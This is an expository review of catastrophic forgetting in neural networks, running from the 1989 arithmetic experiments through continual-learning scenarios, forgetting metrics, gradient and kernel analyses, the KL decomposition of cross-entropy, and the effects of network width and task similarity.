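# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks and the part played by classification losses

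## What catastrophic forgetting is and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting, also called by its older name, catastrophic interference, is a rapid, severe loss of performance on earlier data after a neural network trains on new data. It is the chief obstacle to continual learning, in which one model is trained on a sequence of tasks or a changing stream of data with little or no access to earlier data. It also costs money, because training only on new data damages the model. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that when relevant new data turn up after an expensive training run, practitioners in industry tend to retrain the entire network from scratch on all the data.

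Neural networks forget partly because every training example adjusts the same shared set of numbers, the network's weights. Some forgetting may also come from softmax cross-entropy, the error score that most classifiers minimise during training. It has been harder to establish how much softmax cross-entropy contributes, and discussing this requires a few terms.

### From an input to a loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image enters the network as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. The vector of activations that the body of the network passes to the last layer, called the output layer, is the representation. The output layer has one weight vector per class. The dot product of a class's weight vector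 and the representation is that class's logit, a raw score that can be any real number.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

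Training also needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the output is. Cross-entropy looks only at the probability $p_y$ that the network gave to the correct class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y$$

In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and every weight is then moved a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run repeats this thousands of times, using only a small batch of examples each time. Because old and new inputs pass through the same weights, a step that improves the answers on new inputs can also change the answers on old ones. Researchers call this change interference.

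### Ones and twos

Researchers in the 1980s knew that learning a new task would interfere with what a network had already learned, but they expected the interference to be mild. Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes needed for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen tested this expectation by training a network on arithmetic.

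Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the network that McCloskey and Cohen had trained on addition, and describe it in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Twelve input units coded each of the two numbers to be added, and the remaining four coded the operation. Half of the output units coded the tens column of the answer and half the ones column. McCloskey and Cohen first taught the network the 17 "ones" sums, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it made no mistakes. They then taught it the 17 "twos" sums, testing it on the ones sums during this training.

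After one pass through the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100 to 57 per cent, and after two passes it was 30 per cent. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that it then fell to 20 per cent within five passes, 1 per cent after ten and zero by the fifteenth. The same network learned all the sums when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them together in random order, so the forgetting was not caused by a lack of capacity.

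McCloskey and Cohen considered this forgetting catastrophic in comparison with people's. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually, whereas a network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on a similar pair of lists forgot its first list abruptly.

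Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, studied the problem with a different task. He used encoder models, which learn to reproduce their input as output. He trained them on items one after another, as in a human memory experiment, and then tested what they had retained. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell studied items from new ones either declined with more learning or rose and then fell. French notes that Ratcliff varied both the size of the patterns and the type of network, so the forgetting was not specific to one architecture.

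Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted the basic result but disputed its scope. In their replication, with 16 sums in each set and no overlap between the sets, the average number of ones answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. They then retrained the network on the ones, mixed with a set of unfamiliar "threes". Performance on the ones rose from 12.5 per cent to 86.3 per cent in three passes and to 97.5 per cent in five, and the network relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes. This advantage in relearning, which psychologists call "savings", means that a network can fail nearly every question about old material while its weights still hold useful information about it.

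Hetherington and Seidenberg also objected to the teaching schedule, because no child learns all the ones sums and then all the twos with no revision. When they phased in new sums while phasing out old sums, the network still got 91 per cent of the ones sums right after 2,730 further trials that contained none of them. Arithmetic is a favourable case, though. French describes later work by McRae and Hetherington in which catastrophic interference vanished when a network had first trained on a random sample from a highly structured domain, presumably because each new item then resembled what the network had already learned. He adds that a few reminders cannot repair every case of forgetting.

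The arithmetic network in the 1989 experiment had no softmax. Each output unit had its own target, 0.9 for on and 0.1 for off, and a rise in one unit did not force the others down. So catastrophic forgetting does not require softmax cross-entropy, though we can't tell from this experiment whether that loss makes forgetting worse.

### Stability, plasticity and the first deep networks

Any system that learns over time has to respond to new input without being radically disrupted by it. This is the stability–plasticity dilemma. Freezing a network's weights makes it perfectly stable but stops it from learning, while letting them change freely may leave it with only what it learned most recently. French considers the problem fundamental because the single set of shared weights that causes forgetting also lets a network generalise to inputs it has never met.

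The subject then went quiet for some years. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, brought it to the networks of the deep-learning revival. They trained networks with two hidden layers and a softmax output on an old task and then on a new one, using three pairs of tasks:

- the same handwritten digits twice, with the pixels scrambled differently the second time;
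- positive and negative Amazon reviews from one product category, then from another;
- Amazon reviews paired with a two-digit recognition task, as an example of tasks with little in common.

They compared four activation functions (the non-linear functions between layers), each with and without dropout. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of units each time an example passes through the network, typically about half of the hidden ones. All units stay on at test time. For each of the eight combinations, they trained 25 networks with randomly chosen settings, such as layer size and learning rate. They then plotted the lowest error that any of the 25 networks reached on the new task for each level of error on the old one.

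Dropout gave the best results on the new task, the best on the old task and the best compromises between them for all three pairs. The ranking of activation functions changed from one pair to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that dropout may help because it allows larger networks. On the ordinary digit task, their best network with dropout had 56 per cent more parameters than their best without, and a larger network might have spare capacity for a second task. This explanation fits the first two pairs, where dropout never reduced the size of the best network, but not the dissimilar pair, where dropout improved the results while shrinking the best network for most activation functions. Goodfellow and colleagues did not explain that result.

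Their procedure was also lenient. They decided when to stop training on the new task by watching the error on old and new validation data together, which is impossible without the old data. The curves therefore show the best achievable trade-off, and ordinary sequential training can do much worse. Dropout did not solve the problem. More than a decade later, Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning*, reviewed 81 methods for learning from a live stream of data and still listed forgetting among the key challenges.

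Goodfellow and colleagues note that forgetting is not unique to neural networks. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, has a convex objective, meaning roughly that its loss has a single lowest point. Training it on a second task therefore leads to the same solution wherever it started, so it keeps nothing from the first task except where the two tasks happen to be similar.

### Three ways to ask the question

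How much a network appears to forget depends heavily on what it has to do in the test. The usual illustration is Split MNIST. MNIST contains 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and the split version divides them into five tasks of two digits each, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. The network trains on one pair at a time and never returns to an earlier pair. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three settings by what the network must work out at test time.

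Suppose the test image is a 5. In the task-incremental setting, the network is given the pair that the image belongs to, 4 and 5, and only has to choose between them. In the domain-incremental setting, the network is not given the pair and has to decide whether the image is the first or second digit of its pair, which is the same as deciding whether the digit is even or odd. In the class-incremental setting, the network is not given the pair either and must choose among all ten digits.

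van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, ran all three versions with networks of the same size, 20 times each. The table gives final accuracy averaged over the five pairs, for a network that trained on the pairs in sequence with no protection against forgetting and for one that trained on all the data at once.

| Setting | Question about the image | Pairs in sequence | All data at once |
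|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 4 or 5? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Even or odd? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which digit, 0 to 9? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

The right-hand column shows that none of the three problems is hard in itself. After sequential training, a network that got the last pair entirely right and the other four entirely wrong would score 20 per cent, almost exactly the class-incremental result. One that got the last pair right and guessed at random between two answers on the rest would score 60 per cent, almost exactly the domain-incremental result. The task-incremental result of 84.3 per cent is well above what such guessing would give, so in that case the network keeps some usable knowledge of the old pairs.

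The class-incremental setting is the hardest because the network must distinguish between classes it never saw in the same stretch of training. A network that learns to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, could keep both skills intact without learning to tell a 1 from a 2. It must first work out which task an image comes from and then solve that task, and the first step is usually harder. In the task-incremental setting, the network is told which task it is. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) point out in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* that if each task held a single class, naming the task would reveal the answer.

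This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of what the network had to decide at test, because the loss also affected the old classes differently in the two settings. In the task-incremental runs, each pair of classes had its own output units, and only the current pair's units took part in training. In the class-incremental runs, all ten units were active throughout.

The addition experiment of 1989 is closest to the domain-incremental setting. The ones problems have answers from 2 to 10 and the twos problems from 3 to 11, so nearly every old answer was still in use while the network learned the new sums. In a class-incremental problem, the old classes become absent classes, meaning that they have no examples in the current training data. The choice of loss is most strongly suspected of contributing to forgetting when classes are absent.

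### Putting a number on it

The standard measures start from a table of accuracies. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the model on every task each time it finishes training on one. Here is such a table for a made-up run of three tasks, in per cent:

| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 98 | | |
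| After training on task 2 | 40 | 97 | |
| After training on task 3 | 25 | 55 | 96 |

Write $a_{k,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $k$, and $T$ for the number of tasks. Average final accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

Here the average is (25 + 55 + 96) / 3, or 58.7 per cent. Papers quote this figure most often, but it can hide whether a model forgot an old task or failed to learn a new one. A model that scores 0 on its first task and 100 on its second has the same average, 50, as a model that keeps its score of 100 on the first task but scores 0 on the second.

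The forgetting measure of Chaudhry and colleagues isolates the loss. For each task except the last, it takes the best accuracy the model ever had on that task before the final round of training, and subtracts the accuracy it has at the end. The mean over those tasks is

$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}\right)$$

Accuracy has fallen from 98 to 25 on task 1, a loss of 73 points, and from 97 to 55 on task 2, a loss of 42. Mean forgetting is therefore 57.5 points. The mean excludes the last task because the network has not trained on anything since.

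Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced, compares the final accuracy on each task with the accuracy right after the model learned it:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\right)$$

In the example, backward transfer is −57.5 points, which is the forgetting measure with its sign reversed. The two match because accuracy on both old tasks was highest right after the network trained on them. They differ when later training temporarily improves accuracy on an earlier task. Chaudhry and colleagues give an example in which accuracy on the first task is 70, 80, 60 and 50 per cent after four successive tasks. Forgetting is 30 points, measured from the peak of 80, while backward transfer is −20, measured from the initial 70. Positive backward transfer, which is uncommon, means that later learning has raised accuracy on the old tasks above its initial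 level.

A model that learns little has little to forget, so it can get a good forgetting score without learning the tasks well. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure intransigence, the gap in accuracy on the newest task between a reference model trained on all the data together and the model trained in sequence. Accuracy also depends on the test setting. The same trained network scores higher when it chooses only between the two digits of the correct pair than when it chooses among all ten, so a forgetting score is hard to interpret without knowing which setting was used.

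All these measures depend only on whether answers are right or wrong. A wrong answer does not prove that the network has lost the information, as the relearning experiments of 1989 suggest. To test for what is left, researchers can train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the network's frozen representation.

Over a long sequence of tasks, a network can also become steadily worse at learning new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. In an accuracy table, loss of plasticity lowers the diagonal entries, which show accuracy on each task immediately after training on it, while forgetting lowers the entries below the diagonal.

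## How a gradient step on new data changes old answers

The formula for a single step of gradient descent shows where interference comes from. Write $w$ for the list of all the weights, $L_B$ for the loss on new data and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. One step replaces $w$ with

$$w' = w - \eta\,\nabla L_B(w)$$

The gradient $\nabla L_B$ is the list of slopes that backpropagation calculates from the current batch. The old data appear nowhere in this formula, but the step still changes the loss on them, $L_A$, by approximately

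$$L_A(w') - L_A(w) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A(w)\cdot\nabla L_B(w)$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the step improves the old answers along with the new ones. If they point in opposing directions, the old answers get worse. When a network trains on a mixture of old and new data, a later step on old examples soon repairs the damage, but in sequential training the network does not see those examples again.

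Just after the network has learned the old task, $L_A$ is near a minimum and its gradient is near zero, so the first step on new data barely raises it. The loss rises more as the weights move away from that minimum. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) bounds this rise over a whole training run. The old training loss increases by at most a term that depends on the squared step sizes, minus the accumulated alignment between the old and new gradients. With a constant learning rate, the squared-step term grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the learning rate keeps falling from one task to the next instead of resetting, this term shrinks as the tasks get longer, though such small steps also limit how much the network can learn.

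This limit holds for any architecture, provided that the loss and its gradient do not change too abruptly as the weights move. But the alignment depends on the path the weights take during training, so predicting forgetting from the two datasets alone requires a simpler model.

### A model with two weights

In a linear model, the prediction is the dot product $w \cdot x$ of the weights and a list of input features $x$. A network with a frozen body and a trainable output layer is a model of this kind, with the representation as its features. Take the squared error $\tfrac12(w \cdot x - y)^2$ as the loss, where $y$ is the target, and suppose that the model has learned task A perfectly, with weights $w_A$. Training on task B then changes the weights by $\Delta$. Each prediction on an old input $x$ moves by $\Delta \cdot x$, and since the old error was zero, this movement is the new error. The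 average loss on task A therefore rises from zero to half the average of $(\Delta \cdot x)^2$, or in matrix form

$$L_A(w_A+\Delta) - L_A(w_A) = \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top \Sigma_A\,\Delta, \qquad \Sigma_A = \mathbb{E}_A[x x^\top]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_A$ means the average over task A's data. The matrix $\Sigma_A$ is the second moment of the old features, and its entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the average product of features $i$ and $j$. If a direction has a dot product of zero with every old input, the weights can move any distance along it without changing any old answer, so that movement adds nothing to the forgetting.

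Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, calls this quantity the interference energy. The formula is exact when the features stay fixed, some setting of the weights solves each task perfectly, and training minimises squared error by gradient descent.

A model with two weights illustrates this. Task A is a single example, $x = (1, 0)$ with target 1, which the model has fit with $w = (1, 0)$. The top-left entry of $\Sigma_A$ is 1 and the others are 0, so forgetting is half the squared change in the first weight.

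Let task B also be a single example, $x = (0.6, 0.8)$ with target 0. The model initially predicts 0.6. The gradient for one example is the error multiplied by $x$, so every step moves the weights along the line through $(0.6, 0.8)$. Descent stops when the prediction reaches 0, at $w = (0.64, -0.48)$. The prediction for task A has fallen from 1 to 0.64, and its loss has risen by $\tfrac12 \times 0.36^2 = 0.0648$. The formula gives the same number, since $\Delta = (-0.36, -0.48)$ and only the first entry affects task A's loss.

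The model could have learned task B without forgetting any of task A, since the weights $(1, -0.75)$ give 1 on task A and 0 on task B. But gradient descent in a linear model reaches the solution to the new task that is nearest to where it started. It found a solution 0.6 away from the starting point, while $(1, -0.75)$ is 0.75 away. Ordinary distance between weights does not reflect which weights the old answers depend on.

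Other choices for task B give quite different results:

| Task B input | Task B target | Weights after task B | Rise in task A's loss | Weights that solve both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.0648 | (1, −0.75) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | none |

With the input $(0, 1)$, training changes only the second weight, which task A does not use, so it causes no forgetting whatever the target. With the input $(1, 0)$, the two tasks have different targets for the same input, so no set of weights can satisfy both. The best compromise sets the first weight to 0.5 and leaves a loss of 0.125 on each task.

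Störk checked the formula on 160 random pairs of tasks with a linear model, and it matched the measured forgetting to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Störk then tested it on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, split into five pairs of classes. A fixed random layer turned each image into 300 features, and Störk trained only the output layer. Predicted and measured forgetting had a correlation of 0.999. Each pair of digits effectively used only about two directions in the 300-dimensional feature space, which left many directions free for the other pairs.

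When two tasks conflict, keeping updates out of the directions the old task uses only shifts the loss to the new task. In one of Störk's tests, ordinary training raised the old task's loss by 13.94. Confining the updates to unused directions, as the gradient-projection remedies discussed later do, cut that rise to almost zero but left a loss of 13.94 on the new task. Unused directions also run out. If the model has $d$ features and each task uses $r$ directions of its own, there is room for $d/r$ tasks, and in Störk's simulations losses began to appear at just that point.

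### What changes in a deep network

In a deep network, training changes the features themselves, so $\Sigma_A$ does not stay fixed. A Taylor expansion gives a formula of the same shape:

$$L_A(w_A+\Delta) - L_A(w_A) = \nabla L_A(w_A)^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top \bar H_A\,\Delta$$

$$\bar H_A = \int_0^1 2(1-u)\,H_A(w_A + u\Delta)\,du$$

The matrix $H_A(w)$ holds the second derivatives of the old loss at weights $w$, which describe its curvature there. The integral averages this curvature along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, and the factor $(1-u)$ makes curvature near the old weights count more. The first term is zero if training on task A reached a point where the gradient is zero. In a linear model with squared error, the curvature is $\Sigma_A$ everywhere, so the expansion reduces to the earlier formula. The expansion assumes that the loss has second derivatives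 along the line.

Störk compared the two formulas on networks in which every layer was trained. With the curvature fixed at its starting value, predicted and measured forgetting correlated at about 0.93 to 0.95 in shallow networks at moderate step sizes, but at only 0.2 to 0.4 in deeper ones. At a learning rate where the fixed-curvature formula gave correlations of 0.77 to 0.87, averaging the curvature along the line raised the correlation to 1.00 at every depth tested.

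The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the average depends on where training on task B ended, and Störk estimated it by measuring the old loss at up to 21 points along the line. Anyone with the old data and the final weights can measure the forgetting directly. The expansion does establish that deep networks also have harmful and harmless directions, and that these shift during training. A method that records the harmless directions only once will therefore go wrong in a deep network.

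Depth also makes repetition a less reliable cure for forgetting. If the two-weight model trains on task A and then task B a second time, its error on task A falls from 0.36 to about 0.13, and further rounds bring the weights ever closer to $(1, -0.75)$. In *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) asked whether nonlinear classifiers behave as well. They used the logistic loss, the two-class form of softmax cross-entropy, with a very weak penalty on moving the weights from their previous values. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, training on each task is equivalent, up to the overall scale of the weights, to moving to the nearest weights that classify all the task's examples with a fixed margin.

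For a linear classifier, the acceptable weights for each task form a convex set, so a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Cycling through the tasks, moving each time to the nearest acceptable weights, leads to a solution that the tasks share. In a nonlinear network the sets need not be convex, and moving to the nearest point for one task may lead away from any shared solution. Schliserman and colleagues show that training can then fail to converge and cause catastrophic forgetting, even in a model with four weights and two tasks. They also prove that training converges if the network starts close enough to a shared solution and the sets are regular enough there.

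### Forecasting which old answers will move

To forecast forgetting before any training on the new task, it helps to follow the network's outputs instead of its weights. Let $f(x)$ be the output for an old input $x$, and let one step of gradient descent on squared error use a new example $x'$ with target $y'$. To a first approximation, the old output changes by

$$-\eta\,K(x,x')\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

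The neural tangent kernel $K$ is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken at an old input and a new one. It measures how much a weight change that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other. A gradient step on the new input changes the old answer only if $K$ is nonzero and the network is wrong about the new input.

If the kernel stays constant during training, the steps add up to a formula for the total change. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, write it as

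$$\Delta f_A = -K_{AB}\,(K_{BB}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,r_B$$

Here $K_{AB}$ contains the kernel values between old and new examples, $K_{BB}$ contains those between pairs of new examples, and $r_B$ contains the errors on the new examples before training on them. The optional penalty on moving the weights has strength $\lambda$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the two-weight example, $K_{AB}$ is 0.6, $K_{BB}$ is 1 and $r_B$ is 0.6. Without a penalty, the forecast change in the old prediction is $-0.36$, which is exactly the change gradient descent produced.

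Everything on the right-hand side is available before training on task B begins. Hidekel and Raviv credit a closely related formula to Doan and colleagues, who in 2021 used it mainly to limit the overall size of forgetting. Their own interest is in which outputs move. They found that the forecast and actual changes had a cosine similarity above 0.99 on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-10, a similar benchmark made from small colour photographs. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction.)

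The forgetting was also concentrated in a few patterns of change. In the Split MNIST analysis, the old outputs formed a list of 500 numbers, which training could in principle have altered in 500 independent directions, each a fixed pattern of changes across the list. One direction accounted for 78 per cent of the squared change, and four accounted for 90 per cent. Across the two benchmarks, between one and six directions accounted for 50 to 90 per cent.

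This concentration depends on how the actual errors on the new task line up with the old task, not just on the kernel, which makes some directions much easier to move than others in any task. Hidekel and Raviv tested this by keeping the kernel but replacing the real errors on the new task with random errors of the same total size. It then took 52 directions to account for half of the change and 217 to account for 90 per cent. With the real errors, learning was about as concentrated as forgetting, with fewer than four directions on average making up 90 per cent of the change in the new outputs.

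The theory's forecast is exact when the body is frozen, the output layer is linear, the loss is squared error and training has converged. When the whole network trains, the forecast is only approximate because the kernel changes too. The overall size of $K_{AB}$ predicted well which pairs of Split MNIST tasks would interfere most (rank correlation 0.88), but it was a weaker predictor on Split CIFAR-10, where the network was convolutional (0.36). The vulnerable directions also drift as more tasks arrive, by an average of 26 degrees on Split MNIST after four further tasks and 34 degrees on Split CIFAR-10. Hidekel and Raviv have no exact version for cross-entropy, because softmax makes the output for each class depend on the others.

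### The same accounting for cross-entropy

An exact account of forgetting under cross-entropy does exist, but it measures the damage after the event. In terms of the logits $z$, the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$ is

$$L = \log\sum_c e^{z_c} - z_y$$

Let $z$ and $p$ be the logits and probabilities for an old input before training on task B, and $z'$ and $p'$ those afterwards. Subtracting the old loss from the new one and rearranging gives, on average over the old data,

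$$\text{rise in } L_A = \mathbb{E}_A\bigl[(p-\mathbf{y})\cdot(z'-z)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_A\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\bigr]$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The last term contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{p'_c}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. If the network had converged on the old task, so that its probabilities matched the true label frequencies for each input, the first term averages to zero. Forgetting then equals the expected KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the old data, as Störk points out.

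Suppose that 90 per cent of people who label a blurred digit call it a 1 and the rest call it a 7, and that the network has learned to give these classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After training on other data, it gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.226$$

which is also the rise in the average loss, from 0.325 to 0.551. Now suppose instead that the digit is always a 1, so that the old network was underconfident. The loss rises by 0.405, and the KL divergence accounts for only 0.226 of it. The remaining 0.179 comes from the first term.

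Convergence in this strict sense is rare. When every label is certain, the network would need infinitely large logits to match the labels exactly, so ordinary training only approaches the limit. The first term can also be negative. In one of Störk's simulations with squared error, a model had memorised wrong labels in its training data. Further training on another task raised its loss on those data by 1.99 but lowered its loss on fresh examples of the old task by 3.37, because it had forgotten some of the wrong labels.

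The gap is easy to measure in language models. Störk trained two models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, on text from four domains in turn. On held-out text, the KL divergence exceeded the actual rise in loss by 0.14 to 0.23 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). The models had converged on their training text but not on the held-out text, so the first term was not zero.

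Some loss can also be unavoidable under cross-entropy, as it was for $x = (1, 0)$ with two targets. This happens only if knowing which task an input came from would change the prediction. In Störk's language experiment, knowing the task hardly ever mattered, because the domain is nearly always clear from the text. The unavoidable part was at most 0.005 nats per token, while the models' total forgetting was 0.164 and 0.399. At least 97 per cent of the forgetting was therefore avoidable in principle, though not necessarily by any known method.

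Squared error has an exact counterpart to the KL formula that also holds for any network. For a perfectly learned task, forgetting equals half the average squared change in the old outputs. Both formulas measure how far the old answers have moved, but neither gives the cause, so the KL formula is not evidence that cross-entropy is especially harmful. Any special harm from cross-entropy must come from the way its gradient pushes the logits during training, which the next section covers.

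### Wider networks and how much they change

Mirzadeh and colleagues found in 2022 that wider networks, which have more units in each layer, forget less, as one might expect given their spare weights. Wenger and colleagues replied in 2023 that the advantage disappeared if training went on for long enough. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that fits both findings.

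Training can be lazy, meaning the features inside the network hardly change, or rich, meaning they change substantially. Under a common way of scaling the initial weights and the learning rate, a wider network trains more lazily, because each feature needs to change less to produce the same output. Another scaling keeps the amount of feature change the same at every width. Graldi and colleagues trained networks of several widths on Split CIFAR-10 under both schemes. Wider networks forgot less under the first scheme but not under the second. On this view, Mirzadeh and colleagues saw a benefit from width because their training was lazy, and Wenger and colleagues saw that benefit disappear because longer training changes the features more.

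Graldi and colleagues then varied the amount of feature learning directly. They divided the network's output by a factor proportional to $\gamma_0$, so that a larger $\gamma_0$ forces the features to change more to produce the same change in output. Forgetting stayed low as $\gamma_0$ rose from near zero, then climbed sharply. The network's average final error was lowest around $\gamma_0 = 0.1$, where it learned new tasks reasonably well without much damage to old ones. The best value was the same at every width. When the network trained on all the classes together, more feature learning was better.

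Graldi and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp rise may have another cause, but they do not settle the question. Their learning rate increased with the square of $\gamma_0$, so the networks with the most feature learning were also trained with the largest steps, which may have been too large.

A mathematical analysis by Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, also makes the benefit of width depend on the length of training. For a network with one hidden layer, they prove that the rise in training loss on an old task is at most of the order of

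$$\frac{\eta T\sqrt{K}}{d\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\eta T\sqrt{K}}{d^2\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)} + \frac{\eta^2T^2K^2}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $K$ is the number of later tasks, $T$ the number of steps per task, $n$ the number of examples per task, $d$ the number of input features and $m$ the width (polylog$(d)$ is a power of the logarithm of $d$). The last term falls as the network gets wider but grows with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the length of training therefore cancels the benefit of a sixteenfold increase in width.

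The result covers only a narrow case. The tasks are artificial clusters of points, and clusters from different tasks are at right angles to one another. The activation function squares its input, and the output weights stay fixed. The width that guarantees negligible forgetting grows as $d^8K^4$, which is roughly 100 million units for just ten input features. That width is sufficient but not necessary, and Taheri and colleagues saw the same broad effects of width, data and early stopping in experiments with other networks and losses.

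More data can reduce or increase forgetting. In the analysis by Taheri and colleagues, more examples of the later tasks reduce forgetting, because the gradient becomes less noisy while the number of steps stays fixed. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) studies learning from a live stream and finds more forgetting with more data, probably because each new example in a stream brings another update.

### Similar and dissimilar tasks

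The two-weight model suggests why learning a new task can change old answers most when the two tasks are moderately similar. The change in an old answer is the overlap between the two inputs multiplied by the initial error on the new one. Tasks with nothing in common have no overlap, so the old answer doesn't change. Nearly identical tasks overlap almost completely, but the network already gets most of the new answers right, so the error is small. If, purely for illustration, the overlap is $s$ and the initial error is $1-s$, the change is $s(1-s)$, which is zero when $s$ is 0 or 1 and greatest when $s$ is one half.

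*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) found such a peak in a model that many later studies have used. A student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed, randomly chosen teacher network, and then a second teacher replaces the first. The more the two teachers' weights overlap, the more similar the tasks are. Students forgot most when the overlap was intermediate.

Two later studies report the peak only in some networks, but they differ on which ones. Both separate networks by whether the student has specialised, meaning that each of its active hidden units has come to match one unit of the teacher. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, report the peak in specialised networks, while forgetting in unspecialised ones changed monotonically with similarity. Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A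 Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, report the opposite, with a peak in unspecialised networks and steadily less forgetting at higher similarity in specialised ones.

The comparisons differ in at least two ways. Jarvis and colleagues controlled specialisation through the initial weights, whereas Marchetta and colleagues treat it mainly as a result of long training on the first task. For specialised networks, Marchetta and colleagues also compared forgetting at equal progress on the second task, so that a network that learned slowly would not look stable merely because it had changed little. Nobody has shown which of these differences accounts for the reversal.

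Marchetta and colleagues focused mainly on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a popular way of adapting large models. It freezes the existing weights and trains a small correction confined to a few directions. The number of directions is the correction's rank. In unspecialised networks LoRA forgot less than training all the weights, but in specialised ones it forgot just as much. Raising the rank helped the new task only up to the number of features that task needed, while forgetting kept growing. A low rank doesn't guarantee little forgetting because, by the formula $\tfrac12\Delta^\top\Sigma_A\Delta$, a change in a single direction does great harm if the old task relies heavily on that direction.

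These teacher–student models all use squared error, so none of their forgetting comes from softmax cross-entropy. In the model that Marchetta and colleagues analyse, each task has its own output weights, and those of the first task stay frozen while the network learns the second. All the forgetting in that model therefore comes from changes in the body of the network.

In experiments on real images, Graldi and colleagues scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits by varying amounts between tasks. The more alike the tasks were, the more feature learning the network could do (the higher $\gamma_0$ could go) before forgetting rose sharply. When they split a larger image collection into tasks with many classes each, increasing feature learning past a certain point reduced forgetting. In their explanation, a varied first task works like pretraining and produces features that later tasks can use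 almost unchanged.

Overlap in features does the most harm when the same feature means different things in different tasks. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes Li and colleagues' analysis of a small convolutional network. The network forgot the first task when a feature that had been informative in it returned in the second as a strong signal unrelated to the labels. The analysis assumes that all features are at right angles to one another, but real networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, in which case even unrelated features overlap slightly.

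Forgetting has a simpler relationship to task similarity in experiments that define similarity by shared classes. *Formalizing Forgetting* reports that a network forgot its first task more when the last task in the sequence shared fewer classes with it. In a sequence with two similar tasks and four dissimilar ones, forgetting increased as more of the dissimilar tasks came between the similar pair, with no peak at intermediate similarity. But a later task that shares classes with the first also supplies new examples of those classes and none of the first task's other classes, so the experiment mixes the effect of dissimilar tasks with the effect of absent classes.

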